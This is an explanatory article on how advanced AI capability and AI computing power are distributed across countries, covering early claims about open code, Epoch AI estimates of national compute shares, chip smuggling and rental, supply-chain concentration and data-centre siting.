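# Geographic dispersion of AI capability and concentration of computing power

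## What did early writers claim about open code and location?

The geographic dispersion of AI capability is the spread across countries of the ability to build and use advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The concentration of computing power, or "compute", is the degree to which a few countries and companies hold the specialised chips that advanced AI depends on. The two subjects belong together because a government can regulate only what is within its jurisdiction. Much of the concern is about frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. If frontier models can come from anywhere, no single country's rules will bind their makers for long. But if only places with very large stocks of chips can produce them, the governments of those places have considerable power over them and other governments have much less.

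Writers on advanced AI in the 2010s tended to expect AI capability to be spread across many countries. They saw AI mainly as software, much of it open code (published source code that anyone may read, run and change), and a program works as well in one country as in another. The United States and China now hold most of the world's AI chips, so it is worth examining what these writers expected and why.

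### The 2020 survey

Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) wrote *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank. They tried to list every active project that aimed at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. Many of the projects published code, and Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded that this made such work "accessible to anyone anywhere in the world".

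They used only public material. Between June and September 2020 they searched the web, scholarly databases, the company directory Crunchbase and the code-hosting site GitHub, mostly in English, and went through the field's journal and conference proceedings. They counted a project as active if it had left any visible trace, such as a paper or a website update, between 2018 and 2020. They coded each project on seven attributes, including lead country, partner countries and availability of code.

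The search found 72 projects. Of these, 33 had code online and 5 offered it on request. The team found no code for the other 34. The projects were led from 23 countries and had some presence in 37, though the second figure is high in large part because one European consortium, the Human Brain Project, was present in 19 countries. Almost half the projects, 32, were based in the United States, with five in China and four in the United Kingdom. Fifteen countries had one each.

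Baum had done a similar survey in 2017, and the 2020 team went back over that year with its wider search. The restated figures are the ones to compare:

| | 2017, projects in the first survey | 2017, restated with the wider search | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| Countries leading a project | 14 | 20 | 23 |
| Countries with any presence | 30 | 36 | 37 |
| Code online | 25 | 32 | 33 |
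| Code on request | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| No code found | 17 | 35 | 34 |

The number of projects changed very little between 2017 and 2020. The apparent growth from 45 to 72 comes almost entirely from better searching, mainly on Crunchbase and GitHub. The wider search also made the field look less open, because most of the projects it added were small private companies that did not publish their code. More than half of the projects in the first survey had code online, compared with 46% in the revised list for the same year.

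Fitzgerald and colleagues drew a second, opposing policy conclusion from the same data. Since most projects, including most of the larger ones, were in the United States or countries allied with it, a modest group of like-minded governments could write rules covering most of the field. The two conclusions are compatible only if this favourable one is taken to describe where projects were in 2020, and the worrying one to describe where the work could go if those governments became strict. The survey has no data on where the work could go, because the team did not try to identify countries that took part only by using or contributing to open code.

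How seriously to take the worry depends on what a project needs besides code. The survey addresses this in one sentence of its literature review, which states as fact that AGI could come from any place able to attract enough research talent and "assemble modest computing resources". The survey did not test this claim. It did not measure compute, and it acknowledged that it could not assess how capable each project was, because projects seldom publish their computing power or funding. It used staff numbers as a rough substitute. Even by that measure, the field was very uneven. Thirty projects had about five full-time people or fewer, and only four (Blue Brain, DeepMind, the Human Brain Project and OpenAI) had around fifty or more. The survey also noted that the largest had extensive computational resources, which is in some tension with the claim that modest resources are enough.

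The survey also left out projects that worked only on deep learning, the training of large layered networks on data, unless they explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. There were too many to go through one by one. But today's frontier models are all built with deep learning. Fitzgerald and colleagues warned that if AGI could come from deep learning, the landscape would look substantially different from the one they described. The survey is therefore good evidence about the community of researchers who called their goal AGI, but rather weak evidence about who could build the most capable systems.

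### The reasoning behind the claim

The worry about work moving abroad goes back at least to Wilson, in *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* (2013). Wilson observed that international law left bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI almost entirely unregulated, so countries were largely free to develop them without safeguards. Wilson proposed a binding treaty based on the precautionary principle, with a body of experts, a review mechanism, laboratory safeguards and oversight of scientific publication. Fitzgerald and colleagues cite the proposal as a way to stop dangerous AGI work from shifting to unregulated countries. Wilson and Baum also argued for such a treaty in a short article, *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies* (2013).

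Of the three technologies, Wilson thought only bioengineering posed an immediate catastrophic risk, and Wilson's description of it shows what full dispersion would look like. Gene sequences were free to download from public databases. Companies would make a custom genome for a few thousand dollars and mail it to the buyer, and DNA synthesis machines were for sale on eBay. Both the information and the equipment had become cheap. Open code makes the information cheap for AI, but people who argue from openness tend not to address whether the equipment is cheap too.

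Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, gave the fullest account of why AI research might escape regulators. The great public dangers of the twentieth century, such as nuclear technology and industrial pollution, needed expensive and conspicuous sites, so regulators had little trouble finding out who was responsible and where. AI work, Scherer argued, can be

- discreet, because it needs little visible infrastructure;
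- diffuse, because people working on one component may be far apart;
- discrete, because different people may make the components at different times without any coordination;
- opaque, because outsiders may be unable to tell how the finished system works.

Scherer's example was scikit-learn, an open library of machine-learning programs. On a single day in April 2015, nine people made nineteen changes to it, and those who gave a location were in Switzerland, France, the United States and India. Anyone with a fairly modern computer or even a smartphone could join in. Scherer inferred that one country's rules for its own citizens might have little effect on such a project. Scherer also inferred that even large firms could move their AI work offshore if the rules at home became too intrusive, because the infrastructure was cheap and took up little space.

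The example shows that contributors can be anywhere, but not that they could build a leading system together. Scherer, whose article makes the best case for dispersion, made much the same point a few pages later. Google had paid $500 million for the British company DeepMind in 2014 and bought more than a dozen AI and robotics firms in two years. Large, visible companies might well lead the field, and regulators would then find them easily. Scherer wrote that this would be even more likely if computing power proved crucial, because governments, state-owned enterprises, big research institutions and very large companies ran most of the world's top supercomputers. They might then be the only ones able to build strong AI for many years.

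In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom argued that openness would make competition between developers closer. If everyone has the same algorithms and source code, developers differ mainly in compute and data, so more groups can work close to the leading edge and the leader's margin shrinks. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to design and test once the rest of the system works. A developer with a long lead can take the six months and stay ahead, but one with rivals just behind may lose the lead by waiting. The more rivals there are, the more likely one of them is to go ahead without the mechanism. Bostrom added that openness about science and code would spread development across more countries and so make it harder for any one government to take over.

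A small model in Bostrom's notes shows how sharing helps small groups. It assumes that an AI requires *k* key ideas, and that each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. Over *y* years, a lone researcher finds a given idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and a team of *n* finds it with probability *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*). If both must find all *k* ideas for themselves, the team is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to succeed. If *ry* = 0.1 and the team has ten members, *q*/*p* is about 6.6, so with five ideas to find, the team is nearly 13,000 times as likely to succeed. If four of those ideas are public, the team is only about 6.6 times as likely to succeed, even though it has ten times as many people. In a fully open field, ten people in ten different countries would have about the same chance as ten people in one laboratory.

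Bostrom called the model too simple to be realistic, and it has no term for chips. In the main text, however, Bostrom described computing power as "fairly widely distributed (including internationally)". Bostrom thought a company was less likely to gain a decisive advantage by holding most of the world's computing power than by stumbling on a decisive algorithm, but declined to say whether hardware or software would be the bottleneck. If software is the bottleneck, openness favours the small group that adds the last idea, but if hardware is, openness favours those who already have money and power, because they can buy chips.

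Scherer and Bostrom both said that whether anyone could build advanced AI anywhere depended on how much compute the work would need. The 2020 survey repeated their worry and described the compute needed as "modest".

### What a developer needs besides code

A developer of a modern AI model needs code, compute, data and researchers, and publishing the code equalises access only to the first of these. Code can be copied for free. Data is almost as easy to copy if its holder is willing to share it and the law allows it. Researchers can move, but each works in one place at a time, and skill that comes from practice is hard to write down. Compute requires chips, which are physical goods, so a chip that one developer is using is unavailable to others. A large stock of chips also needs a building, cooling and a great deal of electricity.

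The effect of openness also depends on what developers publish. A modern model's code describes the structure of the network and the procedure for training it. Its weights, a very large set of numbers produced by training, contain what the model has learned. Someone who has only the code must repeat the training with their own data and chips, a step that having the weights makes unnecessary. When Scherer and Bostrom discussed openness, they were thinking mainly of source code and published ideas, and the survey likewise counted a project as open if any of its AGI code was online. Companies now also publish the weights of capable models, which spreads far more than publishing code alone would.

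This is because training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. In training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model's outputs fit the data better, and for a frontier model this ties up a very large number of chips for weeks or months. Running the model means computing answers from fixed weights, and a single copy needs only one machine or a few. A university in a country with hardly any chips can therefore run a model it could never have trained. But running a model for millions of users, or running thousands of copies at once as workers, also takes a great many chips, so such a country may have a capability but be able to use it only on a small scale.

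"Advanced AI" can mean the level of the best models at a given date, which keeps rising, or a fixed level, such as what the best model of 2023 could do. As methods improve and chips get cheaper, the cost of reaching a fixed level falls, and more people in more countries can reach it. The cost of reaching the leading level may rise over the same years, so capability can spread by one measure while it concentrates by the other. Both measures matter for policy, because if some danger begins at a fixed level, such as real help with making a pathogen, many people will eventually be able to reach it, however few developers can build the leading models.

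The expectation of the 2010s combined a weak claim and a strong one. The weak claim is that anyone, anywhere, can take part in AI development and reproduce earlier systems. Scherer's contributors to scikit-learn and the survey's 33 projects with code online are fair evidence that people anywhere can take part, and cheaper chips and better methods make it plausible that they can reproduce earlier systems. The strong claim is that anyone, anywhere, can build the most advanced systems. That requires the other three inputs to be as easy to get as the code, and none of these writers offered evidence that they were.

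### Four senses of location

To say where a frontier model comes from, one also has to say what one is locating. Imagine a company with its headquarters in Paris. It trains a model in a data centre in Norway, on chips that belong to an American cloud company, and those chips are an American design that a factory in Taiwan produced. The developer is French, the site Norwegian and the chips' owner American, and the makers of the chips are in the United States and Taiwan. All of these governments have some hold on the project:

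- France can set conditions on the company, its managers and its staff.
- Norway can inspect the site, and controls its permits and its electricity supply.
- The United States can order the cloud company to report on a customer or to stop serving it.
- The countries that make the chips can refuse to let more of them leave.

The survey recorded only the first sense of location, the place from which people led the project, and even that can mislead. It correctly listed DeepMind as based in London, but Google owns DeepMind, so an order from Washington to Google could affect DeepMind as much as an act of Parliament. A country that is prominent on a map of headquarters may be absent from a map of chips, and vice versa.

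### What governing a project takes

To govern AI development, a government or group of governments must learn that a project exists and be able to enforce conditions on it, such as tests before release or limits on who may use the model. It must also keep the project from moving elsewhere to escape those conditions.

Open code that runs on ordinary computers makes all three hard. To learn of secret AGI projects, three early writers, Hughes, Shulman and Dewey, proposed global surveillance, according to Fitzgerald and colleagues. Roughly that much surveillance would be needed if people could build AGI in a dormitory room. A project that needs a large data centre is much easier to notice, because others must sell it chips and supply its power.

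Scherer proposed that an agency certify AI systems, with limited liability for the makers of certified systems and strict liability for the makers of uncertified ones. Enforcement needs a person or a thing within reach of the law, so a scheme like this works on companies with assets and customers but does little against anonymous contributors in several countries. No order can recall a file of weights once people have downloaded it.

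The treaty that Fitzgerald and colleagues took from Wilson was meant to keep projects from moving. Scherer thought a comprehensive treaty would be extremely hard to negotiate, and very unlikely unless countries already had their own regulatory systems or strongly agreed that AI could cause a global catastrophe. But the more easily a project can leave, the more governments need a treaty. A team that needs only laptops can set up in any country that will accept it, while one that needs tens of thousands of chips has to find a country that has them or can still buy them.

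## Where is the world's AI computing power, and who owns it?

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips that China makes itself. The other 18% or so has gone to all other countries combined. The estimate, summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, comes from a database of AI chip imports that the institute introduced in October 2026.

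### From customs records to national shares

No public register lists AI chips by country, and companies seldom disclose how many they keep where. Customs records offer another way to locate the chips, because factories in Taiwan package almost all advanced AI chips, joining the finished silicon to its memory and mounting it so that it can go into a server. A chip for a foreign buyer therefore has to leave Taiwan, and the customs offices at both ends normally record the shipment.

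To turn those records into national shares, an analyst subtracts the chips that leave each country from those that arrive, because adding up all imports would count some chips twice. Suppose Taiwan ships $10 billion of chips to Mexico, where factories build them into servers, and Mexico then ships servers containing $9 billion of those chips to the United States. Subtracting assigns $1 billion to Mexico and $9 billion to the United States. The analyst then converts dollars into computing power. A dollar usually buys more computing power when spent on a newer chip model, so the analyst must know or assume which models were in each shipment. Chips that never cross a border need a separate estimate, which Epoch bases on domestic production data.

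The method has limits. A smuggler may declare servers as something else. The records show that a chip arrived, but not whether anyone switched it on, and the chip's owner or user may be in a third country.

In a Taiwanese news article, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (roughly, "US takes over 70% of global AI compute, widening its gap with China"), 何 (2026) reported that the US share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, and that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number. 何 attributed both figures to Epoch, but they deserve less trust than the 72% and 10% in Epoch's own summary. The article also wrongly describes Epoch as part of the University of Washington.

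If the 18% figure is right, the average chip in China would have about half the power of the average chip elsewhere. China has 18% of the chips and 10% of the computing power, so its average chip has 10/18, or about 0.56, of the world average. Everyone else has 82% of the chips and 90% of the power, so their average chip has 90/82, or about 1.10, of the world average, roughly twice China's figure. The gap has been attributed to China's reliance on lower-performance chip models and to US export controls, which require a licence before certain goods go to foreign users.

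If the 78% figure for the first half of 2026 is right, the US share is growing. For example, if that half-year accounted for a third of all the compute since 2022, the US share before 2026 would have to be about 69% to give the overall 72%.

### Why other counts differ

The older, widely quoted figures of 75% for the United States and 15% for China come from a different kind of data, Epoch AI's list of clusters, which are large groups of AI chips that work together as one machine. The figures are each country's approximate share of the listed clusters' total performance as of May 2025. Germany, Japan and France, which used to be leaders in scientific supercomputing, had only marginal shares. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper that analysed this data, linked the change to companies' growing share of the total and the shrinking share held by governments and universities.

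The list covered only an estimated 10–20% of world capacity. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used the same data, warned that the Chinese figures are lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure. The list can undercount Chinese compute and still give China a larger share (15%) than the customs data does (10%), because the share also depends on how much American compute is missing. For example, if the true ratio of American to Chinese compute were 7.2 to one, as in the customs data, and Epoch had found 13% of American capacity and 19% of Chinese capacity, the list would show the ratio it did, about five to one. The dates also differ, and American buyers have received a great many chips since May 2025.

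*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported Epoch's count of more than 60 very large AI data centres that were running or under construction in July 2026, three of them Chinese. Together they had the capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip from the American company Nvidia. Liang gave this as about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute, which would put the world total near 44 million. That total is rough because some of the sites were unfinished. Counting sites also makes China look closer to the US than it is if Chinese sites are smaller. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) estimated that the Horinger site, which the Chinese company Huawei equipped with its own chips, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

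Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. This share, Epoch's lowest figure for China, had fallen over time and was smaller than that of any one of the top American cloud companies. Epoch estimated ownership by assigning chip sales to buyers. It estimated the sales from financial reports, company disclosures and analysts' coverage, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

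Smuggling probably explains much of the difference between 5% and 10%, because the ownership figure leaves out chips that entered China in breach of US export controls. Epoch's median estimate is that these chips make up about a third of the compute in China, so including them would raise the 5% to about 7.5%. Some of the remainder may come from Chinese chipmakers other than Huawei, since the ownership data counts only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips for China, and some from chips in China that belong to foreign companies.

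### Territory, ownership and use

The customs figures measure computing power by territory, and the ownership figures measure it by the nationality of the company that owns it. For the US, the two numbers happen to be nearly the same. Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers (companies that own very large networks of data centres) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The five are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle.

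The 71% and the 72% cover different sets of chips. The hyperscalers' total includes chips they own in Ireland, Malaysia and elsewhere abroad, while the US total includes chips in states such as Tennessee and Texas that belong to other companies, such as those in Colossus 2. Most of the world's AI chips are probably in both sets, which gives the US government jurisdiction over both the site and the owner.

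The two measures can differ greatly for smaller countries. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements, from raw materials to finished services, and records which countries hold a position in each. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions, but only one of the recorded activities takes place on Swiss territory. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while four activities take place in Vietnam, including chip assembly and testing. Liu and Turobov point out that neither hosting an activity nor being home to the company behind it is enough by itself to give a government control. These counts don't measure volume, so they cannot show how much compute either country has.

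Epoch AI notes that its ownership data does not track who uses the chips, and that most frontier developers do not own the chips they train and run their models on. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have relied heavily on larger companies' data centres. A list of owners therefore shows whose permission most developers need, but does not reliably show who can build a frontier model. A government could learn a great deal about very large training runs from about half a dozen companies.

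### Which countries have any

National shares show how much compute the leaders have, but not how many countries have none. Vili Lehdonvirta, Bóxī Wú and Zoe Hawkins, then at Oxford, looked into this in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024). They took a census of cloud regions, the places where the big cloud companies rent out computing from local data centres, and recorded which AI chips customers could rent in each. From the results they sorted countries into three groups:

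- "Compute North" countries host chips powerful enough to matter for developing AI, including training.
- "Compute South" countries host chips better suited to running models that someone has already trained.
- "Compute Desert" countries host no AI chips in the public cloud.

The *New York Times* published newer data from the Oxford group in June 2025. Only 32 countries, about one in six, had AI data centres of this kind, and American and Chinese companies operated more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations used for AI work.

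The census is a good test of whether a local company or university can rent AI chips under its own country's laws. It is less useful for estimating national power, because it records which types of chip are on offer but not how many, so a country with a few hundred can fall in the same group as one with a million. It also leaves out chips that companies keep for their own use, as Meta does, and the supercomputers of governments and universities. People in a "desert" country can still rent chips across a border or use a model over the internet, but their government has no data centre on its own soil to which it could apply rules.

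### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but many have reached China anyway. In *Diversion and resale*, published in April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The evidence on diversion, where a shipment for another country is redirected to China, comes mainly from indictments and journalism, which cover only the cases that prosecutors or reporters have found. Epoch AI has to estimate the rest with a model, which is a large part of why the range is so wide.

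The estimate of China's total varies considerably across this range. If 660,000 is a third of China's compute, the total is about 2 million H100-equivalents, of which 1.3 million were imported legally or made in China. With that 1.3 million fixed, the total is about 1.6 million under the low estimate and about 2.9 million under the high one. The American lead, seven to one at the median, would be nearly nine to one in the low case and about five to one in the high case.

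Other estimates are similar. Epoch says its estimate is somewhat higher than those of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and the newsletter ChinaTalk, though each median falls well within the others' ranges. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 advanced chips for 2024 and 2025 alone, equal to one or two of the leading supercomputers of early 2026. This figure counts chips, not H100-equivalents. Since one of Nvidia's newest chips counts as more than one H100, the figure may well be close to Epoch's median once converted.

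Trade statistics also provide some evidence of chip smuggling. When servers go from Malaysia to China, both customs offices should record them. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two sets of records for 2024–25. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is what one would expect if exporters hid the destination from Malaysian officials and importers had no reason to hide the origin from Chinese officials.

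Such gaps can also have innocent causes. If a server goes from Malaysia to China through Hong Kong, Malaysia may record an export to Hong Kong while China records an import from Malaysia. At roughly $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server's cost, $3.2 billion would buy about 80,000 chips, an eighth of Epoch's median estimate. If that estimate is right, most of the smuggling took other routes or does not appear in this comparison. Still, China's records suggest that national shares based on customs data may include some smuggled chips.

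*WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting to go to mainland China. Beijing had let in some H200s, and several large internet companies had obtained roughly 10,000 each, but it had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 has about the same raw computing power as an H100, with more memory. The Hong Kong stock would therefore be nearly as large as everything smuggled in through 2025, by Epoch's median estimate, and would add about 30% to China's total computing power at the end of that year. The Chinese government was holding these chips back, so US policy is not the only cause of compute shortages in China.

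### Chips that Chinese developers rent abroad

A Chinese developer can also rent chips abroad and use them over the internet. These chips appear under Malaysia or Japan in the customs data and under the cloud company in the ownership data. Epoch's smuggling estimate excludes them because they never enter China.

Chinese companies commonly rent computing power in other countries. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained recent language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank. In December 2025 Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company to use 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips. At least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought access to restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries. Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia on contracts of five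 to seven years. Such rentals were legal under US law as of May 2026.

The Tencent deal covers 15,000 new B200s. A B200 has a little over twice the computing power of an H100, so the deal amounts to perhaps 35,000 H100-equivalents, less than 2% of China's own stock. It would take many such deals to change the national comparison, but that many chips in one place are enough for a company to do a large training run, and they are better than the chips Tencent could legally import.

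In November 2026 the United States moved to restrict the practice with new Commerce Department rules that gave cloud providers 90 days to obtain licences. To get a licence, a provider must prove that no restricted customers are using its chips. According to seldon.report's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to south-east Asia* (2026), which summarises a *Financial Times* article, Nvidia then told manufacturers, including Dell and Supermicro, to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply. Banks withheld about $500 million of credit from a Singapore cloud company that had planned to lease chips to ByteDance.

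seldon.report also notes that $104 billion of Nvidia's 2025 revenue went through its Singapore subsidiary, and treats this as a measure of what the halt puts at risk. It is a poor measure of how much compute Southeast Asia has. A company may book a sale in one country and deliver the goods to another, and if chips worth $104 billion had stayed in the region in one year, the customs data would hardly leave only 18% for all countries outside the United States and China.

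Third countries have only 18% of the world's compute, which limits how much rental outside the United States can matter. If Chinese developers rented a third of it, which is surely too high an estimate, they would have the use of 16% of the world's compute, against 72% on US territory. The ratio would fall from about seven to one to 4.5 to one. Even if they rented all of it, the ratio would be about 2.6 to one.

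### How large is the US lead?

Writers on US policy towards China often express the US lead in computing power as a single ratio, ranging from seven to one to ten to one. *America and China*, Dan Wang's November 2026 essay in the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency, gives the United States roughly seven times China's compute capacity. Epoch's customs shares, 72% for the United States and 10% for China, give about the same ratio. Counting only the chips of early 2026 gives a ratio of about eight, using the 78% US share reported in the press and assuming that China's share stayed near 10%. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) puts the lead at about nine to one.

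Claims of a ten-to-one gap in computing power between the US and China usually compare companies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu combined, and that OpenAI outspent them by even more. Minimax and Zhipu are fairly small, and much larger companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance also develop models in China, so the ratio is good evidence about those two developers but not about the country as a whole.

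| US lead | What it compares | Source |
|---|---|---|
| about 5 to 1 | Performance of known clusters in each country, May 2025 | Epoch AI |
| about 7 to 1 | Compute that has gone to each country since 2022, including chips China makes | Epoch AI |
| about 7 to 1 | National compute capacity, November 2026 | Freedom Frequency |
| about 9 to 1 | National AI compute, October 2026 | Parrack |
| over 10 to 1 | Spending on compute in 2025, Anthropic against Minimax and Zhipu together | Epoch AI |
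| nearly 14 to 1 | Compute owned by five US hyperscalers against all Chinese companies, end of 2025, without smuggled chips | Epoch AI and Epoch AI |

The national estimates of seven, eight and nine to one are compatible, given how uncertain the smuggling figures are. Seven to one is probably the best single estimate for comparing the compute on each government's territory, because it rests on the broadest data and includes China's own chips. It will probably be out of date soon, either because the American share is still rising or because Beijing lets in the chips in Hong Kong.

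The relevant ratio depends on what the compute is for. Parrack asks whether the United States could reasonably run frontier research below full speed for safety, and uses the national ratio to estimate how much AI each country could put to work. If the United States has nine units of compute and China has one, and each uses half a unit for research, the United States has 8.5 units left and China has 0.5, so the United States could deploy 17 times as much AI.

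Parrack compares individual developers to assess the race to build better models, and the US lead is much smaller at that level. A leading US lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Parrack thinks this may make the US lab's research only about 1.9 times as fast, because research is hard to split into parallel tasks. This is roughly consistent with research speed rising with the square root of compute.

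The difference between nine and 3.5 also means that the leading US lab's share of American compute is about 40% as large as the leading Chinese lab's share of Chinese compute. American compute is spread over more big users. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips in one project while American companies kept competing with each other. The national ratio would then overstate the American lead in research, since one project with all of China's compute would face several American labs, each with only part of America's.

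## Why has computing power not spread the way code has?

Copying a program costs almost nothing, but a second data centre costs about as much as the first. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) describes one very fast project, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Builders began clearing land in February 2025, and about 110,000 chips were running by October. By June 2026 the site had the computing power of 1.1 million H100s and had cost an estimated $35.8 billion.

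Many buyers could not acquire large amounts of computing power at once, even if they all had the money. Advanced silicon wafers, high-bandwidth memory and chip packaging have all been scarce since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, and they limit how many AI chips the world can make. So the location of computing power depends on who can make chips, who can buy them, and where the buyers can get electricity.

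### From chip design to server

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and AMD, Google and Amazon design most of the rest. Their engineers use specialised software, mainly from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens.

Nvidia then pays a factory to make the chip. The factory uses light to print circuits onto thin discs of silicon called wafers. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print with it. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to make most of the world's advanced wafers and cuts them into dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations.

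The calculating dies need memory that supplies data very quickly. This high-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory dies, and nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. It makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. TSMC also does most of the packaging, which connects the memory to the calculating dies through thousands of tiny wires. Manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro then build the packaged chips into servers in Taiwan, Mexico and elsewhere.

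Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured the concentration of most of these steps with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which antitrust agencies use. The index is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage market share, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal suppliers score 1,000. US agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

| Step | Main suppliers | Leading share | Index |
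|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium production | China | 99% | 9,804 |
| EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | about 10,000 |
| Advanced logic wafers | TSMC (Taiwan) | 92% in Taiwan | not available |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | about 57%, largest firm | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | 90% | 8,100 |
| Chip design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | 74%, three firms | 2,030 |
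| AI chips | Nvidia (US) | 86% | not available |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google (US) | 63%, three firms | 1,410 |
| Use of frontier models | about a dozen developers | 19%, largest firm | about 1,150 |

Akimitsu concludes that the AI industry is most concentrated in its physical inputs, while most public debate is about model developers. That seems right for firms, but the table scores gallium by countries' shares and everything else by companies' shares. For a government, the country is often what matters. The three largest cloud companies are all American, so by country the cloud market would score at least 63², or 3,969, instead of 1,410. Memory would rise from 4,174 to about 6,600, because two of its three suppliers are South Korean. The cloud score is also based on revenue from all cloud computing, which is only a rough guide to who has AI chips.

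A high score does not show how hard a supplier would be to replace. China put gallium exports under licence in 2023 and banned their sale to the United States in 2024. A higher price would do little harm, because if gallium were 0.1% of a chip's cost, a tenfold rise in its price would make the chip only 0.9% more expensive. The danger is that buyers cannot get gallium at all. But gallium is a by-product of aluminium ores, which many countries have, so other countries could build refineries. Akimitsu found that reserves of other minerals, where figures exist, are also less concentrated than refining. EUV machines are much harder to replace. Epoch AI expects that China, despite its efforts, will not have its own until after 2030.

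### What decides where a data centre goes

Most of these suppliers are outside the United States, yet most of the chips end up there, probably mainly because American companies buy them. According to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), the largest US technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, out of almost $1 trillion that companies and governments will spend on data centres worldwide. That is about two-thirds of the total, close to the hyperscalers' 71% share of the world's AI compute. Even buyers elsewhere who can afford the chips may need a US export licence.

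A company that has chips and money still has to choose a site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model to compare ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the United Kingdom and the United States. They imagined a hyperscaler building the same 100-megawatt data centre in each, with Nvidia chips and its own cash. The inputs were

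- the cost of chips, construction, cooling and on-site power;
- electricity, maintenance and staff;
- taxes and tax incentives;
- the time from project approval to first operation;
- revenue over twelve years, plus the value of the business after that.

In the United States, such a data centre would be worth about $10 billion over its life. The model gives these losses for changes in its circumstances:

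| Change | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| 18-month delay | $877 million |
| 12-month delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| 6-month delay | $353 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| 20% tariff on servers from Taiwan, with 60% of it passed on to the buyer | $172 million |
| Immediate tax deduction for equipment ends | $61 million |

Delay is so expensive because a site of this size would earn nearly $200 million a month. Cheap electricity matters little, because electricity costs less than 5% of revenue in the model's US case. Cheap land and labour also matter little, because chips and other computing equipment make up 70–80% of the construction budget and cost about the same everywhere. The exact figures for delay deserve some caution, because the first six months cost $353 million, the second $190 million and the third $334 million. There is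 no obvious reason for the dip, so it may come from the way the model divides up time.

The UAE ranks first, with a value 3.5% above that of the second-placed United States. Finland, Canada and India are next, and Germany is last. The order largely follows how quickly projects are completed. A typical project takes about 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The US figure assumes a state that welcomes data centres, such as Texas. Another year of delay would move the United States down to fifth, and building a year faster would move India up from fifth to second.

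Delays in building data centres come mostly from the wait for electricity. A grid connection can take up to seven years in Germany or northern Virginia, and up to ten in the Netherlands. Large transformers take more than two years to arrive in North America. Many American developers avoid the queue by generating power from gas on site, though this costs more and is hard to do for the largest sites. xAI put the turbines for its Colossus 2 data centre just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. In the UAE, officials can tell state-owned utilities to give AI projects priority.

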